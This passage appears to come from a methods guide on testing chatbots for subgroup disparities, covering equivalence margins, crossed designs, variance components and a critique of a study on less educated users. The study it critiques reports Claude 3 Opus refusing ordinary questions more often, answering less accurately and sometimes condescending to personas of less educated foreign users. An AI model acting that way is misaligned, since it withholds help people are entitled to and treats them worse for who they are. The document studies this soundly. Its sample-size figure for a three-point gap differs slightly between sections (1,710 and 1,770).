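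Vohra and Ravikiran used margins equal to disparities that an earlier audit of charitable-aid decisions reported. The table shows their comparisons of Black and White job applicants on a 1-to-5 rating and in a ranking of four candidates. The last column gives the far end of the 90% interval.

| Outcome | Estimated gap (95% interval) | Margin | Largest gap not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 (+0.002 to +0.092) | 0.090 | 0.084 |
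| Ranking, first sample | +0.03 (−0.15 to +0.20) | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 (−0.044 to +0.060) | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The first ranking result was not significant, but it did not establish equivalence. The data excluded a gap as large as the margin only after the researchers added 12,000 more candidate rankings. A gap can also differ from zero and still be smaller than the margin, as in the rating result, whose 95% interval narrowly excludes zero before correction for multiple tests. For loans and emergency care, the ranking data were too imprecise to detect or exclude a gap of 0.067.

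A test that finds no gap should be able to detect a gap that exists. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to the rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but for a planted 0.10 the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

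Setting the margin to the size of an earlier gap can show only that the new gap is smaller than the old one. In a safety test, the margin should depend on the harm a gap could cause. If both groups have a true failure rate of 10%, a test needs about 1,710 independent conversations per group to have 80% power to show that the gap is under three points. If clinicians decide that even a one-point difference in missed suicide risk matters, the test needs about 15,400 per group.

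## Tracing a gap to the model, the persona or the judge

A gap too large to be chance can still come from the tested model, the cue, the simulated user, the items or the judge. Each of the earlier checks covers one of these causes. If a tester runs them as separate experiments, the measured effects may not sum to the whole gap, because the effect of one cause can depend on another. A crossed design avoids this problem by testing every combination.

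### One design for all the checks

Suppose a tester has two groups, three cues (a stated label, a first name and a dialect) and two sources of user messages (recorded ones, and live ones from a simulated user). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. With the same 200 scenarios in each, the tester collects 2,400 conversations. Three judges score every conversation, and people label a random sample from each condition. Judges are the easiest part to vary, because they score conversations that already exist.

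Dialect needs special handling because adding it to a message changes the wording. The tester rewrites the recorded messages in the dialect, and a native speaker checks that the content hasn't changed.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups on the same scenarios | Topic and level of risk | An uneven item mix |
| Both groups with the same recorded messages | What the user writes | Differences in the simulated user's messages |
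| Label, name and dialect for the same group | Scenario, content and judge | A reaction to only one kind of cue |
| One response scored under swapped labels | The response | A judge that reacts to the label |
| Judges' and people's labels for the same responses | The whole conversation | Judge errors that people do not share |
| The same condition run twice | Everything | Variation between runs |

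If the gap survives one of these comparisons, the explanation in the last column cannot account for all of it.

A tester who cannot run all 12 conditions could run the live simulated user with names only. This would show how much the simulated user's messages contribute to the gap when the cue is a name, but not whether they contribute as much when the cue is a label or a dialect.

### Which part of the test matters most

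Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each part of a test adds to the variation in its results. For a subgroup gap, the simplest approach is to apply it to the gap itself. For each combination of cue, scenario and judge, the tester subtracts the reference group's score from the focal group's. A judge's general strictness and a scenario's general difficulty cancel out. The tester then splits what is left:

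gap = average gap + cue effect + scenario effect + judge effect + everything else

Each effect has a variance, called a variance component. A large judge component, for example, means that the size of the gap depends heavily on which judge scores the responses. If V is a component and n the number of cues, scenarios or judges, the variance of the average gap is:

V(cue)/n(cue) + V(scenario)/n(scenario) + V(judge)/n(judge) + V(rest)/(n(cue) × n(scenario) × n(judge))

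A full analysis also includes components for pairs, such as cue and judge together. Leaving those out, suppose the variance components are 4 for cues, 400 for scenarios, 3 for judges and 600 for the residual, in squared percentage points. With one cue, one judge and 200 scenarios, the variance is 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12, so the standard error is 3.5 points. An unlimited number of scenarios would reduce it only to 2.6 points, because the cue and judge components would remain. Using three cues and three judges with the same 200 scenarios would reduce it to 2.2 points.

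In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this limit on ordinary benchmarks, with AI systems in place of user groups. Nine judges scored up to 59 systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the question set, for the test to tell them apart. With unlimited questions, they would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points.

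The limit almost disappeared when the judges chose between two responses instead of scoring each one alone, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. In a fixed-prompt persona test, the tester can show a judge the two groups' responses side by side, in both orders, as Eloundou and colleagues did.

Repeated runs can make a test look more reliable than it is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models, each using four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings counted as error. Five runs of one model and wording raised this to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models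 and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so these figures show how the method works and do not describe any real model.

Messing found the same problem in real data, using votes between pairs of chatbots. The reference value was an average over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, a conventional 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained that value only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. More data narrowed the interval around that one judge's average, which differed from the whole panel's. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find the largest components before spending the rest of the budget.

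The method gives very imprecise estimates when a part has few versions. In Kishore's example, the component for differences in strictness among three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A persona tester with three cues should therefore report the gap for each cue and limit the claim to those cues.

The other weakness is that a bias shared by every judge adds nothing to the judge component. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated models, which all gave longer texts higher scores than people did. The combined ratings were reliable and agreed well with people, so the bias was visible only when Kishore compared the models' errors with text length. Similarly, if all three judges are five points too strict toward the focal group, they will agree perfectly on a gap that is five points too large.

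Software can also hide variation in a judge's answers. In Anand's study, a caching service initially returned stored answers for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### An invented nine-point gap

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot fails a safety standard in 21% of conversations with simulated users from the focal group and 12% of those with the reference group, according to a judge. The tester goes through three checks, averaging over the three cues:

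1. **Item mix.** Half of the focal group's scenarios were high-risk, compared with 40% of the reference group's. The measured failure rate is 20 points higher in high-risk scenarios for both groups. Giving both groups an even split raises the reference group's rate to 14%, and the gap falls to seven points.
2. **Judge error.** People label a random sample of responses from each group. The judge's failure rate turns out to be three points too high for the focal group and one point too high for the reference group. The corrected rates are 18% and 13%, a gap of five points.
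3. **User messages.** The tester replays the same recorded messages for both groups and corrects the judge's labels again with a new human sample. The rates are now 16% and 13%, a gap of three points.

The remaining three points are an average of five with labels, three with names and one with dialect. The separate figures are more informative than the average because they show that this chatbot reacts most when users state their group, so a developer knows where to look for the cause.

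The parts of a gap are also less certain than they look. Suppose the three-point gap in the replay has a standard error of 1.4 points, including the uncertainty from the human labels. Its 95% interval is about 0.2 to 5.8. If the five-point gap with live messages has the same standard error and the two errors are independent, the interval for the two-point difference attributed to the messages is −1.9 to +5.9. The tester could report evidence of a gap in the replay, but could not confidently say that the messages contributed to the original gap. Using the same scenarios in both conditions usually narrows the second interval, because some of the errors cancel.

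### Why the order of the checks matters

The example attributes two points to the judge and two to the user's messages. A tester who replayed the messages before correcting the judge could get a different split. The table shows the gap for all four combinations of judge and messages, after the item mix is made equal. This assumes that the judge errs more for the focal group only when it reads the live messages.

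| | Judge's labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Live messages | 7 | 5 |
| Replayed messages | 3 | 3 |

Correcting the judge first reduces the gap from seven points to five, and the replay then reduces it to three. In the opposite order, the replay reduces it from seven to three, and correcting the judge changes nothing. Both orders end with a three-point gap, but the messages seem to account for two points in the first order and four in the second.

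Both orders are valid, because two of the points arise only when the simulated user writes differently for the focal group and the judge misreads responses to that writing. Averaging the two orders would assign three points to the messages and one to the judge. The full table is more useful, because it shows that a better judge would remove the two points that depend on both causes, even if the simulated user stayed the same.

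The mix of items raises a similar problem when the gap varies by scenario, as in the earlier example of political prompts and career advice, so a tester should choose the mix beforehand and report it.

### When the replayed points are a real harm

The two points that disappear in the replay may still be a real harm, even though they are not part of the label effect. If people in the focal group write the way the simulated user did, the chatbot fails them more often because of how they write, even if it ignores their group.

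Language models respond to such differences. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests written in Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Improving one aspect of a prompt's fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but poorly organized prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to get responses with the same faults.

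These effects are small for each aspect of fluency, but a less fluent writer may be weaker in several at once. The size of the effects is uncertain, because a model produced the imperfect English and the judge's quality scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55). Some of the less fluent translations may also have lost part of the original request, since human raters gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

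A gap can also arise from how people use a chatbot. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 318 university students took a short course in Python or game theory, and two thirds of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT. Students from higher-ranked universities, and those who already knew more, were generally more likely to attempt a problem before asking GPT for help or to check its answers. Adjusting for this behavior reduced the link between background and exam score by 14–19% in game theory and by about 31% in Python.

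The students chose how to use the chatbot, so these percentages do not prove that how they used it caused the difference. If it did, a replay test that gave every student the same messages would leave out that part of a real gap, because the chatbot might respond identically to identical messages and still help some students less than others.

Simulated users can exaggerate group differences, as Chen and colleagues found in survey answers. The tester therefore has to compare the simulated messages with real ones from each group to find out whether the two points reflect a real harm.

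### A published claim about less educated users

Claude's 11% refusal rate comes from "LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users", which Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. They conclude that language models perform worse for users who have less education, speak poorer English or come from outside the US.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ). A short first-person biography came before each question, except in a control condition. All the questions were multiple-choice. The researchers marked each response as correct or incorrect, or as a refusal if it endorsed none of the options. They ran every experiment four times.

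The most informative experiment used biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and similar wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
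| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |

Claude's results strongly support the claim for one combination of traits. Its accuracy on science questions was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one, but the same gap between the American users was only 2.4 points. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment, but in another its science accuracy fell by two to three points for less educated users. Llama's results do not fit the claim well. Llama answered more science questions correctly for the less educated American than for the more educated one, and it did significantly better on misconceptions with three of the four biographies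 than with none.

The refusals follow a similar pattern. Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% to 3.8% for every other type of user and 3.6% for questions without a biography. GPT-4 refused less educated foreign users 0.03% of the time and Llama 1.83%, both slightly below their rates without a biography. MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, reports that "the models" refuse these users more often, but this was true only of Claude.

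### What the design excludes and leaves open

Every user asked the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the differences. The test had no simulated user whose messages could drift, and an answer key left little room for judge error in the accuracy scores. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 25-point drop on 1,000 questions. It may explain some of the smaller differences, because the researchers marked results as significant from p < 0.1. Their tables of matched and country-specific biographies contain 96 comparisons, and about ten would pass that threshold by chance.

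The tone ratings are less reliable than the accuracy scores. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for more educated users. But they did the rating themselves, and some of the replies they quote mention the user's village or fishing, so it would have been hard to hide the user's group from a rater.

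The biographies leave the most room for other explanations. In the main experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared users such as Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, with Jimmy, who fixes cars in a small Texas town, and Alexei, who fishes near a Russian village. These users differ in education, but also in job, gender, hobbies, location and writing style. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that the generated biographies were exaggerated and might have inflated the results.

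The matched biographies remove most of these differences, but each describes only one person. Results sometimes varied widely between biographies of the same kind of user, although the researchers report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies. Llama answered 67.4% of science questions correctly for the educated American in the matched set, but about 90% for two Americans whose biographies the researchers had adapted from those of real PhD students. This gap of over 20 points is larger than any effect of education in Llama's matched results. Claude's accuracy for less educated Iranians also varied, from 69.3% with the matched biography to about 80% with two others.

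Claude may also have confused the user's identity with its own, as models did in the study by Vijjini and colleagues. It answered a question about investing by saying that people "in my village" do not worry about such matters, and one about amniotic eggs by saying that its schooling had been practical and it had never heard of them. The instructions did not explain what the biography was for, so Claude may have been playing the user. Other replies clearly address the user. For example, Claude refused to discuss bombs with a less educated Russian user but answered the same question when there was no biography. Both kinds of reply are failures, but only the second shows the model withholding information because of who is asking.

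The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus answered multiple-choice questions much less accurately, and refused more of them, when the questions followed certain biographies of less educated foreign users. The study did not measure effects on real users.

All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the same test on newer ones. The closest follow-up is by Haq and Saldías, who varied race and nationality, not education. In one of the two models they tested, a stated Black identity led to more refusals than a stated White one. Refusals were far rarer when the request was in African American Vernacular English with no stated identity, and rarer still in Singlish. Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent English lowers the quality of newer models' responses, which is consistent with part of the original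 claim. Neither study can show whether current models still treat a stated lack of education as Claude 3 Opus did.

### Which claim the evidence allows

For each kind of evidence a tester might have, the table lists the strongest claim that evidence can support. Each row assumes the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A judge scores the same responses differently under two labels | This label changed this judge's scores |
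| Scores differ between groups under one cue, and nobody has checked the judge for each group | The measured scores differed under this cue |
| The same result with an answer key, or with human labels for both groups | This cue changed this model's responses to these prompts |
| The gap keeps its direction across several cues, many personas and new prompts | The model responds worse to users presented as members of this group, on this kind of task |
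| A gap with live simulated users remains after correction for judge error | The model does worse with these simulated users |
| The same result, with simulated messages that resemble real ones from each group | The model probably does worse with people who write this way |
| Real people from both groups attempt the same tasks, and one group's results are worse | Real users of this group get worse results on these tasks |
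| In a representative sample of real conversations, the model responds worse to one group's comparable requests | Real users of this group are treated worse |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results for Claude support the third row. The invented evaluation's gap has the same direction under all three cues, so it could support the fourth row if the evaluation included enough personas. The evaluation's five-point gap with live messages would support only the fifth row until someone compared those messages with real ones.

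The last two rows differ because a group can get worse results without being treated worse. In the education trial, some students may have learned less because they copied the chatbot's answers. A developer might still want to fix that, for example by having the chatbot ask students to try first, but it is a different problem from the chatbot giving those students worse answers.

### The persona transparency checklist

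Readers can place a study in this table only if it describes its personas well enough. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (AIES 2025), reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers that used personas with language models. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative of any population. In 43%, the target was an unspecified "general population", and 60% used artificial set-ups unlikely to reflect how people use chatbots.

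These figures describe persona research in general. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about bias or fairness, and many of the others aimed to make chatbots more personal or consistent, so the share that discusses representativeness may be different among safety tests. The reviewers developed a checklist with six parts:

- **Application:** What task and ability does the study measure, in what field and for what use?
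- **Population:** Which people do the personas represent, which demographic attributes do they have, and in what form does the model receive them?
- **Data source:** Where did the personas come from, and how did the researchers build or change them?
- **Ecological validity:** Do the personas match the real population and rest on evidence about it, and does the interaction resemble real use?
- **Reproducibility:** Are the code, the full set of personas and adequate documentation available?
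- **Generalizability:** Did the researchers compare social groups, other persona datasets and baselines, and did they disclose funding, limitations and their own backgrounds?

Applying the checklist to the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues would draw attention to the study's weakest point, which is how well a handful of mostly generated biographies represents less educated people. The checklist has no questions about scoring, so it would not reveal a biased judge. A subgroup test should also report the number of personas per group, each cue with its own result, and the judge's error rates in each group.

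### When data from real users are needed

A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from refusing questions after "I am Black" can use a fixed-prompt test to show the problem and check whether a repair works, without data from real users. Real-user data become necessary when a claim is about the size of the disparity people experience, when much of the gap disappears in a replay, or when different cues give conflicting results.

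The more natural ways to collect such data give the tester less control. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people paste the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The wording stayed fixed, while the chatbot used whatever it had stored about each person. When asked to recommend companies, a model without user history named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in people's own accounts. Simulated profiles tended to vary the recommendations even more than real accounts did, so a gap measured with profiles may be the wrong size. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and White women and men, so a tester could use the same design to measure gaps by race and gender.

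*Lost in Simulation* fixed the tasks and let people write their own messages. Each participant attempted four randomly assigned tasks, two harder and two easier, which kept the mix of tasks similar across groups. This design captures the effect of people's wording, but not the effect of the topics they would have chosen.

Everyday conversations also include topics, but they bring back the differences that a controlled test removes. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of conversations with AI companions, reports that GPT-4.1 agreed more often with the beliefs women expressed than with those men expressed. The model may treat women and men differently, or the two groups may have expressed different beliefs. Replaying the same messages with the user's stated gender changed would help separate the two explanations.

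Studies with real users are expensive. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a three-point gap took about 1,770 independent conversations per group. With four conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1 between conversations with the same person, that means about 575 people per group. In *Lost in Simulation*, each participant's four tasks were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. A tester with a smaller budget can collect real messages from fewer people in each group and use them in the replay test, which at least shows how the chatbot responds to the way those people write.
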